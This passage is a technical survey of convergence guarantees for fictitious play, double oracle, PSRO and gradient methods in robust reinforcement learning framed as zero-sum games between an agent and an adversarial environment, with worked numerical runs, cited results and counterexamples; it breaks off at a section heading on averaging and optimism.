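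The optimal-policy oracle is computationally demanding because a best response may depend on the history, so the method is intended for horizons short enough to search the whole tree of histories. The oracle can also be restricted to a set of policies that contains, for every distribution, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best response. The worst-case distribution for this set then forces a regret within $\epsilon$ of the true worst-case value. This distribution is also provably close to the true worst-case distribution if the minimum regret is strongly curved as a function of the distribution. With finitely many deterministic policies, however, that function is piecewise linear, so the closeness result does not apply. An approximate oracle can then lead to a distribution that forces almost as much regret as the true worst case but is quite different from it.

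## Fictitious play: what is proved about its convergence

Fictitious play needs the same two oracles as the cutting-plane method, but it doesn't track a region of distributions or solve a linear program. George Brown introduced it in 1951 to compute equilibria by simulating repeated play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past choices.

### The update rule and a worked run

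Let $x_t$ be the vector that counts how often the agent has chosen each policy in the first $t$ rounds, let $y_t$ be the same count for the adversary's environments, and let $U$ be the table of returns. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, study the version in which both players move at once. The next choices are

$$i_t \in \arg\max_i\,(U y_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j\,(U^\top x_t)_j,$$

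and each choice adds 1 to its own count. The score $(U y_t)_i$ is the total return that policy $i$ would have earned against all the environments chosen so far.

Fictitious play outputs the pair of averages, $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$. The latest choices are always a single policy and a single environment, so they can't solve a game that requires mixtures.

Suppose the running example starts from P1 and E1 and the players break ties in favour of the lower index. The agent's best response to E1 is P1 again, and the adversary's best response to P1 is E2. The agent switches to P2 in round 4. The following table splits the gap into the two players' errors, as before.

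| Rounds | Agent's average | Adversary's average | Gap | Agent's error | Adversary's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | (3/8, 5/8, 0) | (1/8, 7/8, 0) | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 18 | (1/6, 5/6, 0) | (1/18, 17/18, 0) | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 34 | (3/34, 31/34, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

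After two rounds the players are at the pair described earlier, in which the adversary has an exact worst-case distribution but the gap is 5. Over the next 16 rounds the adversary's average moves steadily away from the worst-case distribution, yet the gap falls to 0.89. This happens because the gap is the sum of the two players' errors, and the agent's error shrinks faster than the adversary's grows. At round 18 the agent has the exact robust mixture, but a policy retrained on the adversary's distribution would be trained almost entirely on E2. The swings get smaller over time, and the next low point for the weight on E1 is 0.29, at round 72.

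The run also shows that overshooting ties between choices limits the speed of convergence. While both players repeat choices that remain best responses, the agent's highest score and the adversary's lowest score rise by the same amount each round. The difference between them, which is $t$ times the gap, therefore stays constant, and the gap falls in proportion to $1/t$. This difference is 16 from round 3 to round 37. Before round 38 the score of E1 is 2 below that of E2, so the adversary chooses E1 once more. The agent chooses P1 in the same round, which adds 10 to the score of E1 and nothing to that of E2. E1 overshoots E2 by 8, the difference rises from 16 to 24, and the gap rises from 0.43 to 0.63. If the players could adjust continuously, they would switch at the moment of the tie and never overshoot. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap in continuous-time fictitious play falls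 as $1/t$. Researchers took much longer to work out how fast the overshoots accumulate in ordinary fictitious play.

### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Harold Shapiro extracted a rate from her argument in 1958. With $m$ policies and $n$ environments, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times

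$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}.$$

With ten options per player, the exponent is 1/18, so making the gap ten times smaller could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds. The five-step problem in the previous section had $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, so with two candidate environments the exponent is $1/2^{31}$ and the bound is of no practical use. However, only the options that a run uses count toward the exponent. The running example never uses P3 or E3, so it behaves like a game with two options each, and the bound improves to $t^{-1/2}$. In a large problem, nobody knows in advance how many policies will be best responses.

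Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates where the square root comes from. If both players start alike and break ties alike, they always make the same choice, and they play the three options in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After $r$ runs, $r^2$ rounds have passed, but the highest score has risen only in proportion to $r$. The gap is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds. At the end of each full cycle it equals $4/(3\sqrt{t})$, which is 0.44 after 9 rounds and 0.044 after 900.

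Fictitious play is known to converge at Karlin's rate in two families of games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved this in 2021 for tables whose only non-zero entries are positive and lie on the diagonal, provided each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. In a robust learning problem, such a table would mean that each policy earns a positive return in only one environment. Lazarsfeld and coauthors proved the rate in 2025 for generalised rock-paper-scissors, provided the players start the same way and share a tie-breaking rule. Neither result covers an ordinary table of returns, in which most policies earn something in most environments.

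### Games in which it is slower

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample in 2014. Their table is the $n \times n$ identity matrix, and the gap falls only as $t^{-1/n}$ when an adversary breaks every tie between best responses so as to slow the algorithm. If ties are broken by a fixed order of priority, the same table has Karlin's rate by the 2021 result. This left open whether the conjecture might hold for any sensible way of breaking ties.

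Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, showed that it does not. He built a game with ten options per player in which the gap falls as $t^{-1/3}$ and no tie occurs after the first move. Nine of the options form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is played only once, to set the starting scores. The players cycle through the copies, spending a long phase in each. While they play in one copy, the payoffs that link the copies cancel progress in the others. Phase $k$ lasts about $k^2$ rounds and raises the highest score by about $k$. After $k$ phases, the players have played roughly $k^3$ rounds and the highest score is of order $k^2$, so the gap is of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

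By Wang's formulas, fictitious play takes about 50 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.001 in this game, but fewer than 2 million in plain rock-paper-scissors.

Abernethy and colleagues extend the idea to arbitrarily slow rates. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, the November 2026 version of their paper gives a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options per player in which the gap falls as $t^{-1/k}$. So no fixed exponent $c > 0$ guarantees a rate of $t^{-c}$ for all zero-sum games. Every best response after the prescribed first move is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence in these games. The researchers developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and have formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

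The family starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds each game from the one before. In the first game built this way, phase $q$ follows stages $q$ to $2q-1$ of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The score of an added "endpoint" option stays just below the best score during this stretch, and the option becomes the best response when the stretch ends. Play then moves to a group of "reset" options, which first lower the scores of the old options and then raise them. After the reset, the differences between the old scores match those at stage $q+1$, and the players go through almost the same stretch again at a higher overall level. The counts keep growing, but much of the play repeats earlier play.

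The same arithmetic applies at every later step. If the old game has rate $t^{-1/k}$, phase $q$ of the new game lasts about $q^k$ rounds and raises the highest score by about $q^{k-1}$. Over all phases, the highest score reaches order $q^k$ after about $q^{k+1}$ rounds, so the gap falls as $t^{-1/(k+1)}$.

A rate of $t^{-1/k}$ means that a gap ten times smaller takes $10^k$ times as many rounds.

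| Game and source of the rate | Options per player | Rate | Extra rounds for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | any | $t^{-1/2}$ | × 100 |
| Wang | 10 | $t^{-1/3}$ | × 1,000 |
| Abernethy and colleagues, $k=4$ | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | × 10,000 |
| Abernethy and colleagues, $k=10$ | 116 | $t^{-1/10}$ | × 10 billion |
| Daskalakis and Pan, hostile tie-breaking | 10 | $t^{-1/10}$ | × 10 billion |
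| Robinson and Shapiro, upper bound for any game | 10 | $t^{-1/18}$ | × $10^{18}$ |

The exponents don't determine how large the gap is at a given time. For their $k=4$ game, with payoffs scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, Abernethy and colleagues calculate that the gap approaches $1.7 \times 10^{-56}$ times $t^{-1/4}$. The first phase alone takes about $10^{67}$ rounds, so nobody will observe the slow convergence in practice. These numbers are so extreme partly because the construction uses very large payoffs for the opening move, and rescaling the table to fit them shrinks everything else. Abernethy and colleagues chose their parameters conservatively and do not claim that such extreme numbers are necessary.

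All of these slow games are deliberate constructions, and no result shows that robust learning problems resemble them. But each slow game is itself a small robust learning problem, because any table of returns describes a one-step decision problem with one action per row and one reward function per column. The counterexamples rule out a general guarantee that fictitious play reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. On randomly generated games, plain fictitious play seems to follow Karlin's rate, but whether it always does so on such games is still open.

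### An average that never settles

Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence to the set of equilibria. If there are many worst-case distributions, the adversary's average strategy could approach this set and still keep moving within it. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games the average must keep moving.

One of Moon's examples becomes a robust learning problem if we exchange the two players and add a constant to the returns. Each of two specialist policies earns 1 in its own environment and 0 in the other, and a generalist earns 3/4 in both. Any distribution that puts probability between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first environment holds the agent to 3/4, so all of these distributions are worst cases. While the adversary's average lies inside this range, the agent plays the generalist, which earns the same in both environments and so gives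 the adversary no reason to switch. The adversary therefore repeats one environment until its average leaves the range. A specialist then becomes the agent's best response and eventually drives the adversary to the other environment. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the average swings back and forth between 1/4 and 3/4.

Applied to the adversary, the theorem has four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated option, meaning one that some mixture of the others always beats.
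- The worst-case distributions fill a region of full dimension, so that some of them can be changed slightly in any direction and remain worst cases.
- Every worst-case distribution gives positive probability to every environment.
- The adversary's initial average lies outside the region, which includes the usual case of starting with no history.

Under these conditions the adversary's average cannot converge to any single distribution, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

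The second condition is hard to meet. Moon shows that it holds only if the opponent has an option whose payoff is exactly the value of the game whatever the other player does. For the agent, such an option is a policy with exactly the same return in every environment. If the generalist earned 0.7501 in the second environment instead of 0.75, the only worst-case distribution would put about 3/4 on the first, and by Robinson's theorem the average would converge to it.

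The theorem doesn't apply to the running example, where the worst-case distribution is unique and gives E3 no weight. It also doesn't apply if E1 has an exact duplicate, because the worst-case distributions then form only a line segment. If ties go to the lower index, the adversary never uses the duplicate, and the adversary's average distribution converges. Moon also constructs tie-breaking rules that make the split between two identical options oscillate forever.

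The gap still goes to zero in all these cases, but the distribution may never stop changing.

### Choosing the step size

Fictitious play moves each average a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the latest best response. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the fraction that minimizes the duality gap in each round. A fully greedy choice can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step moves two thirds of the way to paper. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, no further step towards it reduces the gap, so the algorithm stops. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require every step to be at least some small $\delta$, and call the method "almost greedy".

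In their theorem, they claim that the gap falls as $1/(\kappa T)$ after $T$ rounds, where $\kappa$ depends on the game, until it reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$. They also claim that shrinking $\delta$ suitably as the rounds proceed removes the floor. In their rock-paper-scissors experiment with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the gap levels off at a floor a little under $10^{-2}$.

The proof of the $1/T$ rate relies on the ratio of the best responses' lead over the other options to the current gap. Markakis and Santorinaios define $\kappa$ as the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of strategies outside equilibrium, but their proof uses $\kappa$ as a lower bound on the ratio in every round. That would require the smallest value, which can be zero. In the running example, when P1 is paired with a distribution that puts slightly more than half its weight on E1 and the rest on E2,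 P1's lead over P2 can be made arbitrarily small while the gap stays above 5. The argument therefore supports a $1/T$ rate only for runs in which the ratio stays above some positive number, and Markakis and Santorinaios say they were unable to bound $\kappa$.

The almost greedy version was still much faster in experiments. On a random game with 50 options per player, it reached a gap of $10^{-4}$ in just over 4 seconds, while plain fictitious play took about 195. Choosing the step takes a search of about 50 iterations, which is fast when the whole table of returns is in memory, as it was for both methods. In a robust learning problem, computing the gap at a new candidate distribution means solving for another best response, so the extra computation could easily cancel the saving from fewer rounds.

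### Approximate best responses

Everything so far assumes that each player finds an exact best response. The best-understood departure from this replaces the best response with a "softmax", which gives every option some probability and the better options more. If $u_i$ is the expected return of option $i$ against the opponent's current strategy, the option gets probability

$$\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}}.$$

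The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing, and as it goes to zero the softmax approaches a best response. (No-regret methods can be seen as smoothed relatives of fictitious play in a similar sense.)

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, analyse a process in which both players move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the softmax response in each round. With payoffs between $-1$ and 1 and at most $A$ options per player, the gap after $K$ rounds is at most

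$$(1-\beta)^K V_1 + \frac{2A^2\beta}{\tau} + 2\tau \log A,$$

where $V_1$ is a number that depends on the starting strategies. The first term fades as the process forgets its start. A smaller step reduces the second term but makes the first fade more slowly. The last term is a bias from the smoothing itself, and more rounds don't remove it. With three options and $\tau = 0.05$ it is about 0.11, which corresponds to 1.1 in the returns of the running example.

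To get the gap below a target $\epsilon$, the user lowers the temperature in proportion to $\epsilon$ and reduces the step accordingly. Faizal and colleagues show that a number of rounds proportional to $A^3/\epsilon^2$ is enough if the steps shrink in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the round. This holds for every zero-sum table, including the slow games above, and making the target ten times smaller raises this bound about 100-fold. However, the user has to fix the target in advance, and the factor $A^3$ is enormous if every deterministic policy counts as an option. Computing the softmax also requires the return of every option, whereas a best-response oracle only has to find one best option.

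The guarantee is much weaker if each player sees only the payoff it receives in each round and must estimate the value of its options from those payoffs. For this case, Faizal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of rounds that grows slightly faster than $1/\epsilon^8$. Making the target $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by more than 100 million, though fewer rounds may be enough.

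Neither bound covers errors in best responses computed by reinforcement learning, as in the versions of fictitious play that train neural network policies. Softmax errors have a known form, and the user can reduce them by lowering $\tau$, but a learning algorithm may miss the same good policy every time. Suppose that in the running example the agent's oracle never finds P1. It then returns P2 against every distribution, the adversary responds with E1, and both averages converge to these choices. The agent earns 4, while P1 would earn 10 against this distribution, so the true gap is 6. The process still looks finished because the oracle finds no better response, and further rounds with the same oracle will not reduce the gap.

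## Double oracle: what is proved about its convergence

Fictitious play weights past choices by how often the players made them. Double oracle calls the same two best-response oracles, but uses linear programming to compute the best weights for the choices found so far.

### The algorithm and a worked run

The algorithm keeps a list of policies and a list of environments, often starting with one of each. Every round has three steps:

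1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the options on their lists. This gives an equilibrium $(p, q)$ of the restricted game.
2. Find the policy that does best against $q$ and the environment in which $p$ does worst, searching all policies and all environments.
3. Stop if the duality gap is zero or below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, add the two responses to the lists and start again.

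Computing the gap takes no extra work, because it is the difference between the returns of the two responses. In the running example, the algorithm needs three rounds when it starts from P1 and E1.

| Round | Lists | Agent's strategy | Adversary's strategy | Best return against adversary | Worst return of agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1; E1 | P1 | E1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | P1; E1, E2 | P1 | E2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
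| 3 | P1, P2; E1, E2 | (1/6, 5/6, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In round 1, the adversary's oracle finds E2, where P1 earns nothing. In round 2, the adversary moves all its weight to E2, and the agent's oracle returns P2. The third restricted game already contains the solution of the full game, so the algorithm never adds P3 or E3 to the lists. Fictitious play from the same start still had a gap of 0.47 after 34 rounds.

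### A robot and hidden sensors

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches with sensors. Each placement of the sensors gives a different cost function for the same decision process. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it learns nothing about the costs on the way. In one example, the opponent places one sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. The opponent's worst-case distribution puts probabilities of 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28 on four of the 32 placements and nearly zero on the rest.

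McMahan and colleagues first developed a single oracle algorithm from Benders' decomposition, which Regan and Boutilier later used for regret. The single oracle algorithm lists all cost functions from the outset and adds only policies. This becomes impractical when the opponent has two sensors and 100 possible positions, because each of the 4,950 pairs of positions needs its own cost function. The double oracle algorithm uses a second oracle to add cost functions as needed. In McMahan and colleagues' tests, it was faster than both the single oracle algorithm and the direct linear program.

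In the adversary's linear program, each policy is a constraint and each environment is a variable. Double oracle therefore combines constraint generation and column generation, two standard techniques for large linear programs. According to *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014), this often works well because many games have a solution that uses only a small fraction of the options, and because a best response is much easier to compute than an equilibrium.

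### Why it stops at an equilibrium

Suppose the restricted game has value $w$, and neither oracle finds a response that improves on it. Then no policy has a return above $w$ against $q$, and the return of $p$ is at least $w$ in every environment. The upper and lower parts of the gap both equal $w$, so the gap is zero and $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

If an oracle does find an improvement, the response must be new, since no option already on the lists can improve on an equilibrium of the restricted game. Every round except the last therefore makes at least one list longer. Because there are finitely many policies and environments, the algorithm must stop. In the worst case, the lists end up containing every policy and environment, and the last restricted game is the full game.

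The proof holds for any non-empty starting lists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *CAP-DO*, where a planner has to solve many related games. They train a model on games already solved and use it to propose starting lists for each new one. A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because the oracles still search every option in the new game. They also show that if no return changes by more than $\delta$, the gap of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most $2\delta$. For example, if every return in the running example shifted by up to 0.1, an equilibrium of the original game would have a gap of at most 0.2 in the new one.

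In the worst case, the gap can rise until the last round, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A user who has to stop early should therefore keep the agent's strategy with the highest worst-case return so far and the adversary's distribution with the lowest best-response return so far, even if they come from different rounds. The gap of this pair never rises, because each part of the gap depends on only one player's strategy.

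### How many rounds it can take

The termination proof bounds the number of rounds only by the number of options. In the five-step problem with $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, this bound is over two billion. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the algorithm can take exponentially long even when the equilibrium is very simple. A matrix game always has an equilibrium in which the agent mixes no more policies than there are environments, but having a small equilibrium does not guarantee that the algorithm finishes in a few rounds.

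In their main example, two players each choose a number, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number allowed. Against any mixture of listed numbers, the best response is at most one more than the highest number in the mixture, because a player who goes higher still wins every time but never gets the 2 points. The highest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per round.

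This game becomes a sequential decision problem if the players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Each number the adversary can choose corresponds to an environment that the agent cannot observe. The state has to record only which number is ahead and whether the final difference could still be exactly one, so a game with 30 digits needs only a modest number of states, but each player has about a billion numbers to choose from. If each list starts with one random number, both numbers are in the lower half with probability 1/4, and the algorithm then needs at least half a billion rounds. Until the algorithm reaches the highest number, each player could choose $M+1$ and be sure of winning at least 1 point, so the gap never falls below 2.

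This lower bound holds however the algorithm breaks ties. The game used to prove it is a partially observable stochastic game, in which the players act in a shared environment and may see only part of its state. The same argument applies to fictitious play, because its averages also contain only numbers that the players have already chosen.

The result is weaker for extensive-form games, which have a separate node for every possible history. Zhang and Sandholm's example starts in one of $k$ states at random, and each player chooses 0 or 1 once. In the first state, the agent wins if the choices match. In the others, it wins unless it chooses 0 and the adversary chooses 1. The agent should choose 0 or 1 with equal probability in the first state and always choose 1 in the others.

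While the agent plays 1 in the other states, the adversary's choices there make no difference, so its best responses include many equivalent plans. If the oracle always breaks ties unfavorably, it keeps returning plans that differ only in these choices. The gap then stays at $2/k$ for at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds, or about 0.07 for half a billion rounds when $k = 30$. The construction also needs an unfavorable starting point and an unfavorable choice among the equilibria of each restricted game. It fails if the algorithm adds a response only when that response improves the player's return by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether such a rule guarantees fast convergence in all extensive-form games of this kind.

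Double oracle sometimes needs far fewer rounds if a small gap is acceptable. In a third game, the agent chooses a string of $k$ binary digits, and the adversary wins only by guessing it exactly. The equilibrium uses all $2^k$ strings, so an exact solution must list them all. But after $2t$ rounds, neither player can gain more than about $1/t$ by switching strategies, whatever the length of the strings. Zhang and Sandholm also report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in very large games.

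### Infinitely many environments

If friction can take any value between two limits, there are infinitely many environments and the counting argument no longer applies. In the earlier example with the squared reward, the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, both between $-1$ and 1, and the reward is $(0.75a + 0.25b)^2$. Each value of $b$ can be treated as an environment, so this example also has infinitely many.

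Starting from $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the algorithm has both $-1$ and 1 on each list by round 3. Each player chooses between them with equal probability, and the gap is 1/16. The adversary's oracle then finds $b = 0$, which is the exact worst case. In round 4, any probability of playing $a = 1$ between 5/12 and 7/12 is optimal in the agent's restricted problem. If the solver returns 1/2, the algorithm stops with the exact answer. If it returns 7/12, the adversary improves with $b = -1/2$ and the gap is 1/64. If the solver keeps returning the upper end of the shrinking range, the adversary adds $-1/4$, then $-1/8$, and so on. The gap falls by a factor of four each round but never reaches zero.

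*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves a general result for games in which both sets of options are compact and the return varies continuously. For any tolerance above zero, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, and the strategies it returns mix finitely many options. With a tolerance of zero, it may run forever. The strategies may then keep moving between different equilibria, but any subsequence that converges has an equilibrium as its limit. (Convergence here means that the average of every continuous function settles down, as it does for the return of a fixed policy.)

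The theorem doesn't bound the number of rounds. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021), which extends the method beyond two-player zero-sum games, partly explains why such a bound is hard to prove. An equilibrium may have to mix infinitely many options, and researchers can bound the number of options only for particular classes of games.

### Learned best responses and PSRO

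Exact oracles are rarely available when policies are neural networks. Marc Lanctot and coauthors therefore proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Finding a best response to the other player's fixed mixture is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so PSRO trains a new policy against that mixture. It then simulates the new policy against the options on the other player's list to fill in the table of returns.

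PSRO also lets the user choose the mixture the next policy trains against. The equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle, an equal mixture of all past responses gives fictitious play, and the latest response alone gives iterated best response. Bighashdel and colleagues describe many other rules and list robust reinforcement learning among the applications. A common concern is that the restricted equilibrium gives many options no weight, so a new policy learns nothing about them. Projected replicator dynamics, the rule in the original PSRO paper, gives every option a minimum probability. Pipeline PSRO saves time by training several levels of responses in parallel.

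Double oracle stops too early if a learned oracle fails to find an improvement that exists, which may happen. The consequences depend on which player's oracle fails. If the agent's oracle in the running example never finds P1, double oracle can stop at P2 and E1, the same false equilibrium that fictitious play reaches with such an oracle. P2 still guarantees 4, as the result implies, so the only harm is that the agent could have guaranteed 5.

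If the adversary's oracle never finds E2, the algorithm starts from P1 and E1, adds E3 and then stops. P1 then appears to guarantee a return of 7, but its true guarantee is 0. A weak search over environments can therefore leave the agent with a false guarantee, which is more dangerous than ending up with a worse strategy than necessary, as can happen when the search over policies is weak.

If each oracle's response is always within $\epsilon$ of the best one, then when neither response improves on the restricted value $w$, no policy can earn more than $w + \epsilon$ against $q$, and no environment can push $p$ below $w - \epsilon$. The true gap is therefore at most $2\epsilon$. *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) proves a related bound that also covers errors in solving the restricted game. If the oracle is within $\epsilon_1$ of the best response and the restricted solution is within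 $\epsilon_2$ of equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ by switching. This bound is useful only if the user knows $\epsilon_1$, and McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

An unreliable oracle does less harm if its failures are random. Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO with the restricted equilibrium still converges in finite games if the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement. The algorithm must therefore call the oracle again after a failure. If each independent attempt finds an existing improvement with probability 0.3, ten attempts all miss it about 3% of the time. But the user rarely knows this probability, and it is zero if the network can't represent the required policy. Some researchers call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning only that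 the oracle found no improvement in the available computing time.

A common shortcut is to stop when the value of the restricted game changes little between rounds, as *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes. This rule can fail even with exact oracles. If both players in the game of higher numbers start at 0, the restricted value is 0 in every round, so the rule stops the algorithm almost immediately, while the gap is still 4.

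### Mixing at every decision point

Double oracle treats each policy as indivisible. If one policy handles the first half of a task well and another handles the second half well, the restricted game can't combine the two halves, so the oracle has to produce the combination as a new policy.

McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with two separate games of rock-paper-scissors. The first player chooses which one to play, and the second player sees this choice. The second player has three actions in each game and therefore nine deterministic strategies. In 122 of 150 runs with random starting strategies, PSRO with exact oracles added all nine.

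Their alternative, extensive-form double oracle (XDO), puts individual actions into the restricted game. At each decision point, defined by everything the player has seen and done so far, the player may use any action that some policy on its list would take there. Every round except the last must add a new action at some decision point, because otherwise the best response would already be available. The number of rounds therefore grows at most linearly with the number of decision points, while the number of policies grows exponentially.

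In the five-step problem with two states and two actions, the agent has 341 decision points and so 682 actions that can be added. With two candidate environments, the restricted game can grow at most 684 times, compared with a limit of about two billion for ordinary double oracle. But a sixth step raises the number of decision points to 1,365, so problems with many steps remain impractical. Each restricted game is also larger and usually needs an iterative solver. The version for neural networks, NXDO, avoids listing actions by letting players in the restricted game choose which of the trained policies acts next. It has XDO's guarantee only if its learned responses and restricted solutions are accurate enough.

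Bošanský and colleagues had earlier developed a method that adds sequences of a player's actions to the restricted game. If play reaches a situation in which a player has no listed action, the algorithm uses a fixed default action and lets the opponent respond as well as possible. This keeps the bounds valid while the game tree is incomplete.

### Updating without solving each restricted game

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) replaces the linear program with multiplicative weights, a no-regret method that increases the weight of an option each time it does well. The players adjust their weights in every round, and the oracles look for best responses to the opponent's average strategy. After $T$ rounds, the gap of the average strategies is at most a constant times

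$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{T}},$$

where $k$ is the length of the longer list at the end of the run. *Online Double Oracle* describes $k$ as depending only on how many options the equilibrium uses. The game of higher numbers is a counterexample, since its equilibrium uses one number but the lists may have to grow to half a billion.

The factor $k$ comes partly from restarting. Whenever the oracle adds an option, the method resets all options to equal weight and discards what it has learned about them. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new option the weight it would have if it had been on the list from the start. This weight is easy to compute, because an option's total return over $t$ past rounds is $t$ times its return against the opponent's average strategy.

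If two old options have weights 2 and 1 and the new one is assigned 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would give each 1/3. The analysis applies a penalty for each addition, which is larger the more weight the new option takes. If the total penalty grows no faster than $k$, the bound improves to a constant times $\sqrt{k/T}$. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki support this condition with measurements but do not prove that it always holds. The improved bound also covers only deviations to options already on the lists, so it doesn't rule out a damaging environment that the oracle has yet to find.

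### Choosing which response to add

A best response to the restricted equilibrium may be of little use in the full game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem affects every rule that chooses the training mixture from the restricted table alone. For any such rule, any starting option and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ options per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every option. In some of these games, a rule that used the full table would need at most two more rounds than the number of options in the equilibrium.

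Their method, Global PSRO, gets some of this information by testing possible additions. It trains responses to several mixtures and estimates, for each response, how small the gap could become if that response joined the list. It adds the response with the smallest estimated gap, along with the strongest counter-response found during the test. With exact oracles, the method still reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds, provided that the mixtures include the restricted equilibrium and that ties go to the response to that equilibrium. Each round requires training several responses and testing each enlarged list, though sharing one network among the responses reduces the work.

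Anytime PSRO makes a smaller change. It trains each new response against the mixture of listed strategies that is hardest to exploit in the full game, so with exact computation its gap never rises.

Neither method avoids the slow climb in the game of higher numbers. Any mixture of listed numbers has a best response at most one above the highest of them. Global PSRO adds two options per round, so its highest number can rise by at most two each round.

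## Gradient and no-regret methods: what is proved about their convergence

Fictitious play and double oracle need a best response from each player in every round. In gradient methods, each player instead adjusts its own parameters slightly to do a little better against the other's current choice. The parameters can be the probabilities of a few policies or the millions of weights in a neural network. Most guarantees for these methods are weaker than a guarantee of a small duality gap.

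### Why simultaneous steps spiral outwards

Suppose the agent in the running example uses only P1 and P2, with weight $p$ on P1, and the adversary uses only E1 and E2, with weight $q$ on E1. The expected return is then

$$U(p,q) = 12pq - 6p - 2q + 6 = 12\left(p-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 5.$$

The equilibrium is $p = 1/6$ and $q = 1/2$, as before. In gradient descent-ascent with step size $h$, the agent moves up the slope of $U$ in $p$ while the adversary moves down its slope in $q$:

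$$p \leftarrow p + 12h\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad q \leftarrow q - 12h\left(p-\tfrac{1}{6}\right).$$

If we square the two new deviations from equilibrium and add them, the cross terms cancel. The squared distance has grown by a factor of $1 + 144h^2$, so each step multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{1+144h^2}.$$

This is greater than 1 for every positive step size. With $h = 0.01$, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 53 steps, and their distance from it doubles about every 97 steps.

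The growth stops when a probability reaches 0 or 1, but the players keep circling. The nearest boundary is $p = 0$, at a distance of 1/6. Once the players have touched a boundary, they stay at least 1/6 from equilibrium, because each later step either increases the distance or ends on a boundary. If the players take turns instead of moving together, small steps keep them circling at a roughly constant distance. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents can fail to converge whether the agents update together or in turn.

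### Averaging, unequal steps, regularisation and optimism

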